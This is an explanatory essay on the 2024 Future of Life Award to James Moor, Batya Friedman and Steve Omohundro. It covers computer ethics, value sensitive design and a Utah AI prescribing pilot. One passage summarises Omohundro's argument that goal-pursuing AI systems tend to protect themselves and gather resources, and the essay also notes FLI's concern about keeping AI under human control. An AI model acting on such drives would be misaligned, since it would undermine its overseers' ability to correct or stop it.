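# The 2024 Future of Life Award to Batya Friedman, James Moor and Steve Omohundro

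## The award and why FLI chose these three

The Future of Life Award recognises people who did the world a great service and got little credit for it at the time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has given it since 2017. In December 2024 it went to James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who had died that September; Batya Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington who studies how people and computers interact; and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. FLI honoured them "for laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety".

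Computer ethics is the study of how computers change society and which policies for their use are justifiable. Typical subjects are privacy, software ownership and responsibility for program errors. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. A system can be misaligned without any bug in its code, for example when it maximises a score that its designers meant only as a rough proxy for what they wanted.

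The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others founded FLI in 2014. Its mission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. It spent about $17.4 million in 2024, including nearly half on grants and $5.3 million on policy research and advocacy. That year it backed a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed, and convened a panel of experts to grade six AI companies on their safety practices. FLI therefore takes a side in the debate about AI, which scholarly societies that give awards usually do not.

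### Who can win, and who decides

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* page, winners must have helped make today "dramatically better than it might otherwise have been" without receiving much recognition at the time. FLI's earlier criterion was narrower. When it honoured the biologist Matthew Meselson in 2019, it described the prize, in a press release carried by Harvard's Belfer Center, as one for a heroic act done despite personal risk and without reward. The current wording requires neither heroism nor risk, so FLI can more easily honour someone for an article in a philosophy journal.

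Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and sits on its board, funds the $50,000 that each winner receives. When eight people won in 2022, each got the full amount, as Rutgers reported of its professor Alan Robock. If the same applied in 2024, the prizes cost $150,000 in total.

Anyone can nominate as many candidates as they like, and a nominator whose candidate wins gets $3,000. On the nomination form, *Future Of Life Award*, FLI asks for up to 2,000 words on how the candidate helped to save thousands or millions of lives, or otherwise made the present much better. FLI has also invited researchers to apply for grants to investigate possible laureates, since it knew of its first two winners only because a few journalists had uncovered their stories.

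It is less clear who chooses the winners. On the nomination form, FLI mentions only what happens "if we decide to give the award to your nominee". It names no jury on the form or its award pages, and it does not explain how it compares candidates. By contrast, the Weizenbaum Award, an older prize in computer ethics that Moor won in 2017, has an adjudication committee.

### From averted disasters to ideas about AI

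| Year | Laureates | FLI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Averting nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Averting nuclear war by overriding a Soviet early-warning system |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege | Contributing to the eradication of smallpox |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer |
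| 2022 | Carl Sagan, Paul Crutzen, Alan Robock and five others | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through the science of nuclear winter |
| 2023 | Five makers of the films *WarGames* and *The Day After* | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through storytelling |
| 2024 | James Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety |

The first award honored Arkhipov for a single decision. In October 1962, he was an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain believed that American forces were attacking and wanted to fire a nuclear weapon at the ships above. Arkhipov had the power to veto the launch and did so. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017) tells the story and records that his daughter and grandson collected the prize in London. Petrov was honored for a similar decision. The next three awards were for longer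 efforts with concrete results, such as a treaty or the end of a disease.

FLI was already honouring ideas by 2022, when it gave the award to the scientists who worked out nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war. They changed what people thought such a war would do, though they did not stop any particular war. The film-makers honoured in 2023 did the same with films. The 2024 award differed in the reason FLI gave for it. Every earlier reason in the table refers to a danger that somebody averted or reduced, or to a campaign against one. In 2024 FLI cited foundations instead, without stating how much safer they had made anyone.

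Given its own view of AI, FLI could hardly have said more. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 in Review* (2024), the newsletter that presented the three winners to subscribers, also reported that FLI's expert panel had found all six companies' strategies inadequate for keeping very capable AI under human control. By FLI's account, the danger was still growing, which makes the first half of the criterion hard to apply. We can say fairly definitely how much worse 1962 would have been without Arkhipov, but nobody has a good way of measuring what engineers and lawmakers would have done without the concepts of Moor, Friedman or Omohundro.

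FLI told those subscribers that it gives the award every year, but it seems to have stopped or at least paused. In August 2026, its list of awards still ended with 2024. The Future of Life Institute's year-end newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), mentions no new laureate, and neither do the summaries of the issues it sent between then and early December 2026.

### The announcement

FLI held a private event for the laureates in San Francisco on 8 December. Its press release, part of *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), is dated 9 December and places the event "yesterday". Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing* gives 9 December for Moor's award, probably from the date on the release. Moor had died on 11 September, aged 82. Posthumous awards were not unusual for FLI, whose first award was posthumous, and FLI did not say in the release whether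 it had chosen Moor before his death.

According to the release, FLI went looking that year for people who stood for both the best scholarship and the practical application of computer ethics and AI safety. This suggests that it picked the subject first and the people second. It then gave each of them a part:

- Moor supplied the philosophical framework. FLI credited his 1985 article "What Is Computer Ethics?" with defining the field, and singled out his idea of policy vacuums, situations in which a new technical ability has no adequate rule to govern it.
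- Omohundro dealt with technical risk. FLI called him an early advocate of aligning AI with human values. He is best known for arguing that AI systems with quite ordinary goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, tendencies he named basic AI drives.
- Friedman turned ethics into design practice. She founded value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the making of a technology.

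FLI also linked the three winners' work, writing that Friedman's "operationalizes these ideas", meaning Moor's and Omohundro's. She could have been putting Moor's questions into practice, but she was publishing on value sensitive design in the 1990s, before Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives, so that early work could not have been based on his theory of AI risk. FLI's description makes more sense as a division of labour in which Moor asked what the problems are, Friedman asked how to build with them in mind, and Omohundro asked what could go wrong with machines that pursue goals of their own.

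Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, gave the broadest reason. She traced today's debates about aligning technology with human values to the scholarship of all three, and said they had given scientists, policymakers, activists and the public "the requisite vocabulary and frameworks" to keep up with advances in computing and AI. She credited them with great influence, but her claim is more modest than the award's own criterion, because people can have the right words for a problem without solving it.

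Friedman and Omohundro then appeared together on the popular science podcast StarTalk, in *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro* (2024), released on 13 December. The hosts thanked FLI in the show notes for supporting the episode, so it is part of the institute's publicity for the award rather than an independent assessment. It is still useful for how the two describe themselves. Friedman said she had started out as a software engineer who wanted some confidence that what she built would do good. Omohundro said that for the first half of his forty years in AI he had thought the technology an unqualified good, but that he changed his mind about twenty years ago, when he began to ask what would happen if the field succeeded.

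### How unsung were they?

Moor and Friedman had both received several honours by 2024. Moor received the Making a Difference Award in 2003 from SIGCAS, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) group that deals with computers and society. He also received the American Philosophical Association's Barwise Prize in 2006 and the Weizenbaum Award in 2017. In October 2024, two months before FLI's announcement, *James Moor (1942-2024)* (2024), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, described him as one of the acknowledged founding fathers of computer ethics. Friedman won the Social Impact Award of SIGCHI, the ACM's group on human-computer interaction, in 2012. SIGCHI inducted her into its academy of leading researchers in 2019, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director Batya Friedman inducted into the CHI Academy* (2019). Delft University of Technology gave her an honorary doctorate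 in 2020.

Whether this disqualifies them depends on which of FLI's wordings one uses. The award page refers to recognition at the time of the achievement. Moor meets that standard without much difficulty, because he published his article in 1985 and received the first of these prizes eighteen years later. Friedman probably meets it too. Her own school described her on the cover of The Information School's *iNews 2022* (2022) as "once a lone voice asking hard questions of the tech industry", and although a university magazine is likely to be favorable, the word "once" is about right. In the press release, however, FLI wrote of people "who have not been sufficiently recognized", without specifying a time. That description is harder to reconcile with Moor's and Friedman's many prizes, unless sufficient recognition means fame outside one's own field. Omohundro's recognition had come mainly from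 other writers on AI risk, who built on his argument.

FLI had applied the description loosely before. Sagan was among the most famous scientists of the twentieth century, and Crutzen had a Nobel Prize. Arkhipov and Petrov, who in FLI's words "died in relative anonymity", still fit the description best. Moor and Friedman look obscure enough to qualify when compared with the people FLI honoured in 2022.

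### Omohundro's ties to FLI, and the quarrel of 2023

Omohundro already had ties to FLI. He and Javorsky both signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of other people also signed, so his signature alone is weak evidence of a connection. He had a closer tie to Tegmark, FLI's president when it gave the award. The two men wrote *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), on using mathematical proof to keep AI under control, and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with fifteen others.

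FLI's press release did not mention the papers Omohundro wrote with Tegmark. Readers might have liked to know about them, but the papers are not evidence that FLI chose him out of friendship. The work he is known for predates FLI by six years. FLI does not disclose who chooses the winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tegmark took part in the decision.

The pause letter also set some AI ethics researchers against FLI. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four published a reply on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it drew attention to imagined machine minds and away from what companies were already doing. They said this included exploiting workers,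 taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to address these practices first, by making the firms that build and deploy AI systems transparent and accountable.

FLI's side saw no need to choose between the short-term and long-term risks of AI. The letter had included questions about propaganda and lost jobs as well as about losing control of civilisation, and Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both kinds of risk seriously. Both camps wanted governments to regulate AI companies, but they disagreed about whether warnings about future systems help bring about that regulation or give companies a way to change the subject.

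Twenty months later FLI gave one award to two people from the ethics of computing and one from AI safety. The award may have been meant as a gesture of reconciliation, though this is an inference, since FLI did not mention the quarrel when it announced the award. Javorsky's statement fits that reading, because it puts all three at the root of a single debate about human values. But FLI had other reasons to take an interest in present harms, since it spent part of 2024 campaigning against deepfakes alongside groups such as the National Organization for Women.

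## James Moor: what computer ethics is for

In 1985, when it was not obvious that computers needed an ethics of their own, Moor argued in *What is Computer Ethics?* that existing rules about theft, property and privacy often fail when people apply them to computers. A typical problem starts with a policy vacuum, the lack of an adequate rule for something new. On closer inspection there is often a conceptual muddle as well, because nobody is sure what kind of thing the new rule would be about.

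Moor's example was a policy to protect computer programs. Lawmakers cannot write one until they decide what a program is. If it is an idea, perhaps nobody can own it. The natural protection is copyright if it is a text that expresses an idea, and a patent if it is a process. The choice even affects the facts, since it determines when two programs count as the same one.

Moor used the term "computer ethics" more narrowly than it suggests, for problems in which the computer is essential and people are unsure what to do. He left the theft of an office's computers to ordinary law and ethics, because everyone knows what happened and which rule applies.

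### Why the vacuums keep coming

Moor traced these problems to one property of computers, which he called logical malleability. People can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. He did not think low prices or rapid improvement made computers revolutionary, since pencils are cheap and electric can openers have improved too. He also rejected the idea that computers are really big calculators, because their internal states can stand for anything and arithmetic is only one use among many.

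Moor concludes from this property that people will find uses for computers almost everywhere, because logic applies everywhere. At first they will treat computers as tools for familiar jobs. Later the computer will become part of the job and change what the job is, much as industrial machinery transformed English society in the nineteenth century after decades of trials in a few trades. Rules made for the old activity will then fit badly, and people will disagree about what the new one is. These are the policy vacuums and conceptual muddles that computer ethics deals with, which is why the field matters a great deal.

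Moor thought one sign of the change was that people start asking different questions. For years they had asked how well computers count votes. In the American presidential election of 1984, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The question then became "What is a fair election?", because some people knew the projected result before they voted, and this could have affected whether they voted at all.

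Moor called the two-stage pattern a conjecture, and he based it on a single historical comparison. It has held up well. He expected executives to work from home and shops to debit their customers' accounts electronically, and both are now ordinary. But the argument does not show that computerising an activity always changes its nature, and payroll is still much the same as it was before computers.

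### What users cannot see

Moor knew that some readers would not share his vision of a revolution, so he gave a second argument that did not depend on it. People who use a computer know what they put in and what comes out, but they usually know little about what happens in between. He thought this invisibility was already causing ethical problems.

Some people use the invisibility of computer operations to hide abuse. A bank programmer noticed that interest calculations left fractions of a cent after rounding, and programmed the computer to pay them into his own account. This is theft, but unlike in an ordinary burglary, the computer is essential to the crime, and the bank needs a new policy to detect it. Moor put secret surveillance in the same group, such as when an employer monitors staff through their terminals.

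A program can also contain values that its users do not notice. Moor compared the programmer to a builder, who has to settle many details that the specifications leave open. His main example was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which sometimes suggested one of the airline's own flights when a better flight was available. Braniff, a competitor that had gone bankrupt for a time, sued over the bias. Moor added that even an honest programmer has to decide how to order the flights and how many to list at once, and that any choice favours somebody. Friedman later discussed SABRE in her analysis of bias in software.

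Sometimes the programmers do not notice the values either. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could produce one malfunction leading to another, but not several independent malfunctions at once, which is what they faced in the 1979 accident. John Kemeny, the president of Moor's college, Dartmouth, led the commission that discovered the gap.

Finally, a calculation can be too long for anyone to check. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They split the problem into thousands of cases, and computers worked on them for more than a thousand hours. People could read the program and check any one step, but not all of them. Moor asked how far we should trust such calculations when the stakes are higher, for instance when armed forces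 use computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. His question is harder to answer for today's AI, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that it acquired in training, and an engineer can look at any of them without learning why the model gave a particular answer.

### Machines that decide

Moor had been thinking about computers as decision makers since the 1970s. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued for a more empirical approach, free of both "computerphilia and computerphobia", in which we look at how well computers make a given kind of decision and what happens when we let them. By contrast, Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces the text of an IBM slide from the same year, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never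 be held accountable".

He had used evidence this way to defend his own teaching. According to Dartmouth, Kemeny once summoned Moor, then a new assistant professor, to ask whether he was really teaching a course without lectures. Moor brought the final exams from before and after the change, and the scores had gone up.

He did draw one firm line, concluding that computers should never choose human values and goals. Deborah Johnson (2025), another founder of the field, disputes this in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a tribute for the journal *Minds and Machines*. She suggests that the line is impossible to hold because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Moor's own later example of a program that ranks flights supports her, since any ranking depends on a judgment about what matters to passengers, even if nobody asked the program to choose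 a value.

Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, restated them in 2009 for a general audience, with these examples:

| Kind | What makes something an agent of this kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that helps its owner to be on time |
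| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into its automatic responses | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information and resolve conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

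Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought that cash machines, which already existed, were not very interesting philosophically, and that a conscious machine might never exist. An explicit agent seemed possible and could be useful. After a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, for example, a robot might decide whom to help first more competently and fairly than the officials did. Moor did not think it would need to be conscious, since a chess program can play well without consciousness. He considered computers' lack of common sense a more serious obstacle.

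Moor proposed testing such a machine's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its reasons with those of good human decision makers. But passing this test would not entitle the machine to make the decisions. A robot might be fully competent to choose a woman's next meal, for example, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

Today's language models are hard to place in Moor's scheme. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, compared the scheme with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties according to a system's risk. He classed most current AI, including self-driving cars and content filters, as implicit ethical agents, because engineers have coded their moral behaviour as safety constraints. But he found that the scheme works less well for generative systems, because their outputs can go beyond what the designers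 specified and it may then be unclear who is responsible. He would keep Moor's categories and also rate each system's complexity, autonomy and predictability, which correspond more closely to duties in the Act, such as human oversight. He admits that someone still has to work out how much autonomy or unpredictability should trigger a duty.

The implicit category does not fit the leading language models well. In the constitution for its Claude models, quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the AI company Anthropic favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". That is close to Moor's description of an explicit agent. Leading models can also discuss a moral conflict and give reasons for an answer, which was his test. But the test is weaker than he supposed, because a system trained on vast amounts of human argument can produce a persuasive justification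 that played no part in its decision.

An earlier version of Moor's scheme, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), is less strict. It allows that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had general principles, and might differ from an implicit one only by degree. By that standard the leading language models are explicit ethical agents, though not reliable ones. Some philosophers would reject even this claim. Martin Peterson, interviewed for Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), says that AI can mimic human decisions but cannot truly make moral choices.

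### A current case: software that prescribes

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Moor had died two years earlier, so the following analysis applies his method but is not his view.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews every prescription after it is issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

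The muddle is about whether the software is an assistant or a prescriber. It looks like an assistant while a physician approves each prescription, but much more like a prescriber from the 101st patient, even though the program need not have changed. The same doubt arose over an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore said a chief legal concern was that the system was practising medicine, which the law reserves for licensed professionals.

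Utah had many rules about prescribing, but they assumed that the prescriber was a person with a licence, and the state had no rule for letting software prescribe under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office and the agency that regulates an industry can together change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited time. They used that power here. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla gets relief for twelve months and only for the services in its proposal. It may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and it may not sell patients' data. If it advertises a product to a patient, it must label the advertisement and disclose any business tie behind it. The advertising rule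 deals with the SABRE problem, since a prescribing program could favour a sponsor's cream just as that reservation system favoured its owner's flights.

Changing the rule for one product let Utah write a policy without first deciding whether software can practise medicine. Moor would have found this order familiar. In his 1996 lecture *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, he said that a clear concept comes first logically, but people often notice the missing policy first and then have to go back and forth between the two.

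In the lecture he also explained how to compare policies when no custom exists. He argued that nearly everyone values life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security, and that being ethical means respecting these values in other people as well as in oneself. He applied this to websites that store "cookies", small records of a user's preferences, on the user's computer. Storing cookies secretly is better than erasing the user's disk, telling the user is better still, and letting the user refuse is the best of these. Moor thought that many disagreements about some of these rankings would turn out to be about facts.

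In Utah, cheap and easy treatment has to be weighed against the risk of a wrong prescription. The size of that risk is a question of fact that the acne pilot could help to answer, at some risk to the patients who take part. Utah's medical licensing board was unwilling to accept a similar risk with Doctronic. In April 2026 it sent a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The acne pilot went ahead six months after the board sent it.

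### Did Moor define the field?

Computer ethics existed before Moor, whom FLI credited with defining the field. *What is Computer Ethics?*, a textbook introduction with the same title as Moor's article, traces the field's foundations to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who wrote about the subject in the 1940s and early 1950s and whom later thinkers ignored for decades. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that we ought not to give computers certain tasks even if they can do them. Walter Maner brought the name "computer ethics" into use in the mid-1970s and defined the field as the study of ethical problems that computers worsen, transform or create. Johnson published her textbook *Computer Ethics* in the same year as Moor's article.

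The same editors nevertheless call Moor's definition the most influential since 1985, plausibly explaining that it does not depend on any particular moral theory. Maner and Johnson had both recommended applying established theories such as utilitarianism, whereas philosophers of any school could look for policy vacuums.

Other contributors to the *Minds and Machines* tributes agree about his influence. Tavani (2025) says in *James Moor's Privacy Framework* that the article helped define and shape a field that was just beginning, though he thinks Moor's later work on privacy deserves more attention. In an abstract on PhilPeople, the computer scientists Frances Grodzinsky and Keith Miller credit him with making computer ethics a legitimate object of study. Friends and colleagues wrote these tributes, so they are bound to be generous. But the textbook appeared two decades before his death, and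 it supports FLI's wording if "defined" means that he supplied the definition most people adopted.

### Are the problems new, and where do they come from?

Some critics have doubted that computer ethics has anything special to define. They say that a stolen computer is like a stolen car, and that reading someone's email is like reading their post. Johnson took a milder view in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*. She called the problems new species of old moral issues, because she thought they involve familiar matters such as privacy and harm but have features that make the old rules hard to apply.

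Moor conceded part of this in his 1996 lecture. He agreed that medicine, too, produces policy vacuums and conceptual muddles, for example about patients who are brain dead. But he claimed that no other technology creates so many, so continually and across so much of life, which is why nobody needs a field of toaster ethics. He also thought that Johnson's comparison made the old categories look too stable. Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because people could not read them. When the law later protected programs in machine-readable form, the idea of copyright had changed.

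A more effective reply is that the field does not need unique problems. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, found that none of Maner's examples was uncontroversially unique. They pointed out that this is normal, since environmental ethics also shares questions about the value of life with other fields. In their view, computer ethics is still worth studying separately because it requires its own specialist knowledge and can have its own method.

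Another objection is that companies, customers and governments influence a technology from the start. The picture of a vacuum suggests instead that technology arrives from outside society, already finished, and that ethicists and lawmakers then hurry to catch up. Moor sometimes encouraged this misleading picture, as when he said in 1996 that the computer revolution "has a life of its own". Johnson's account is better on this point. She wrote that policy makers in a sense "made computer software what it is" by deciding how the law would treat it, and that people can and should evaluate a technology at every stage of its development.

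Moor's best defence is his own account of hidden values. In 1985 he denied that technology is value-free, and he compared the programmer to a builder, who makes choices long before anyone moves into the house. But the remedies he discussed were mainly policies for using computers. He gave the programmers of an airline reservation system no procedure for deciding whose interests the list of flights should serve.

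## Batya Friedman: designing technology around human values

Friedman worked out the kind of procedure that Moor's programmers lacked, called value sensitive design. A team that follows it identifies the people who will use a system and the others it will affect, asks what each group could gain or lose, and changes the design accordingly. Friedman analysed bias in software with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, and she developed the method's theory with the psychologist Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning.

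### Three sources of bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A program that refuses loans to people who have repeatedly failed to repay discriminates systematically, but most of us would not call it unfair. It would be biased if it also gave a lower score to every applicant with a foreign surname.

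They then sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias is already present in society, or in the designer, before anyone writes any code. A lending program inherits it if its rules penalise applicants from poor neighbourhoods, as loan officers already did. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from how programmers turn human matters into code. American Airlines deliberately favoured its own flights in SABRE, but a small screen can have a similar effect by accident if the ranking rule regularly pushes one airline's flights off the first page. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around them change. A ticket machine with written instructions may work well until a railway installs it in a town where many people cannot read.

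Designers can look for preexisting and technical bias before they release a system. They can also try to foresee emergent bias, but someone has to keep watching for it after the release.

Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted people to judge software by its freedom from bias as well as by its speed and reliability. Value sensitive design extends the idea to other values, such as privacy and autonomy. Friedman published a first article under that name in 1996. In *Value Sensitive Design*, a summary for general readers, she placed the method in the tradition of Wiener and Weizenbaum, who had urged computer scientists to take responsibility for their machines' effects on society. By the time she and David Hendry, a colleague at the University of Washington, published their book on the method in 2019, other researchers had applied it well beyond web browsers and office software. *The future of value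 sensitive design* (Friedman, Hendry and colleagues, 2020) lists applications to heart implants, cargo drones, nanotechnology and robots.

### How the method works

Friedman suggests starting with a value, a technology or a setting, whichever is most central to the work. The team then lists the direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and the indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it. Designers can easily forget indirect stakeholders because they do not take part in user tests.

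*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) explains the method through three cases, one of which involved a large display screen. A camera filmed a public plaza, and the screen showed the live video in an office overlooking it. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect ones, whom a test limited to the screen's viewers would have missed. In a study published in 2006, Friedman, Kahn and three colleagues surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed another 120 people, some as watchers and some as the watched. Most wanted some privacy even in public. More women than men had concerns, and the women raised them just as much when they were watching.

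For each group the team works out the possible harms and benefits and connects them to values. It does this through three kinds of investigation:

- In a conceptual investigation, the team defines the values at stake and asks whom the technology affects. Philosophy can help here.
- In an empirical investigation, it studies how those people understand and experience the technology, and looks at the relevant laws and policies.
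- In a technical investigation, it examines how well existing designs support the values, and builds new ones that support them better.

The team moves back and forth between these. In the plaza study, the researchers needed some idea of what privacy in public might mean before they could write their questions. They then learned from the answers that people's judgements about privacy also involved physical safety, psychological well-being and consent. An engineer who had planned only to blur faces would have had to reconsider that plan.

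Friedman believes that a technology's features make some uses easier and others harder, but do not dictate what people do with it. A screwdriver is made for turning screws, but it can also be used to dig up weeds. People find uses that nobody planned, and designers respond with new versions. This is close to Johnson's view of how technology develops.

Values can also conflict, as when better security means less privacy. In her summary, Friedman called some of these conflicts trade-offs, although she advised designers to treat most of them as design constraints rather than either/or choices. She has since dropped the word, and her lab now speaks of tensions because, as she told StarTalk, people who assume they must choose between X and Y limit their ability to find something better. The host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, gave the example of car crash tests. Engineers used to put pigs in the driver's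 seat, which may have seemed unavoidable until somebody thought of the crash test dummy. The dummy spares the pig and can carry sensors everywhere.

Some tensions have no such solution. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) collects the field's open problems, and Christiane Grünloh, Naomi Jacobs and Ibo van de Poel, who wrote on tensions, say that some are not resolvable. One technique, which Friedman helped to develop for a company's groupware, is to look for value dams and value flows. Designers avoid dams, which are features that some people strongly oppose, even if they are few, and favour flows, which are features that many people welcome. This is sensible, but when a small group blocks something that most people want, the majority loses something, and "trade-off" seems a fair word for that.

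### Asking before setting a cookie

The early test of the method involved cookies, which Moor had also discussed in his 1996 lecture. Friedman told StarTalk that cookies began as a debugging aid, but the usual account is that Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, devised them in 1994 so that online shops could keep track of what was in a customer's basket. Her point holds either way, because in both accounts cookies were created for something other than the large-scale tracking that followed.

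The conceptual investigation concerned informed consent. The team drew on older thinking about consent to arrive at five criteria, and added a sixth during the work:

| Criterion | What it means for cookies |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The user gets accurate information about the benefits and harms of accepting |
| Comprehension | The user understands that information |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or manipulates the user into accepting |
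| Competence | The user is mentally and physically able to make the decision |
| Agreement | The user has a clear chance to accept or refuse, and can withdraw later |
| Minimal distraction (added later) | The first five do not pull the user away from the task too often |

*Cookies and web browser design*, by Millett, Friedman and Felten, used the criteria to review how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years from 1995. It found that consent had improved, but identified six remaining problems and proposed remedies. For example, both browsers still accepted all cookies by default and did not disclose the likely benefits and harms.

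Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten then redesigned part of the open-source browser Mozilla. Their 2002 paper describes a display at the edge of the user's attention that showed cookies as sites set them. Users could get an explanation of a particular cookie when it arrived and deal with it immediately. Trials during development led the team to the sixth criterion. If a browser keeps interrupting, people stop reading and click whatever closes the request, so asking for consent too often can mean that people no longer really give it.

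The team also found that some remedies had become difficult or impossible because they required changes at levels beyond the browser, according to a University of Washington lecture slide titled *Some Conclusions from Our Work*. A browser can show that a site wants to store something, but not what the company behind the site will do with the information.

The project showed that designers could define a value, use the definition to criticise existing software, and build something different as a result. This mattered because many people at the time claimed it could not be done, as Friedman and Pieter Vermaas recall in the *Eight grand challenges* article. The project did not show that the public's consent became better informed. In 2019 Firefox, Mozilla's later browser, began to block known tracking cookies by default for all its users, which addressed the old problem of defaults by removing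 the need for users to decide about those cookies. The change came seventeen years after the study and followed a long public argument about tracking, so it is weak evidence of the study's influence.

### Rewriting Washington's court principles

Friedman's colleagues later applied the same thinking to the wording of policies. In 2015 the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which she then co-directed, developed a method called Diverse Voices. Small panels of "experiential experts", who belong to or work with a group that the policy might neglect, comment on a draft policy document. The lab tried the method on a white paper about augmented reality, with panels on people with disabilities, prisoners and former prisoners, and women, and on a strategy for automated vehicles, with panels on young people and people who do not drive.

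The most consequential use involved the Access to Justice Technology Principles, which Washington State's supreme court adopted in December 2004 to guide how the justice system chooses and uses technology. The Public Sphere Project describes the court as the first in America to adopt such principles by formal order, after about 200 people and organisations had contributed over three and a half years. Friedman recalled on StarTalk that a committee later updating the principles was satisfied with its draft but worried that it had not reached enough different kinds of people, so it asked her lab for help.

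Lassana Magassa and Friedman convened four panels, one each for legal professionals, current and former prisoners, immigrant communities and rural communities. *Rural Legal Scholarship* (2024), a post on the blog Legal Ruralism, quotes their article at length on the rural panel. That panel's three members were a family lawyer, the city attorney of a town with fewer than 5,000 people, and a legal assistant who worked as a parenting coach. The researchers recruited them with the help of public librarians. Finding and scheduling them took thirty hours, compared with ten for the legal professionals.

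The rural panel agreed that technology should not make the courts less fair, but wanted the principles to reflect that it could also keep human bias in check. Its members asked for training, because equipment is useless if court staff do not know when people may use it. One lawyer described a judge who forbade an assistant to do research on a phone during a trial, although panellists said that judges had not objected to a laptop. The panel also worried that poor translation would leave some people badly represented. Above all, its members thought the draft focused too much on "high-tech". One said, "People need to be heard to feel justice," and the panel proposed "high-touch" as a counterweight.

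The committee added two principles, one on preserving human touch and one on access in different languages. Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025) attributes both to the panels. Friedman explained the first on StarTalk with a prisoner's request. If the state refuses parole, and a parent will therefore miss a child's thirteenth birthday, a human, not an AI, should deliver the news face to face.

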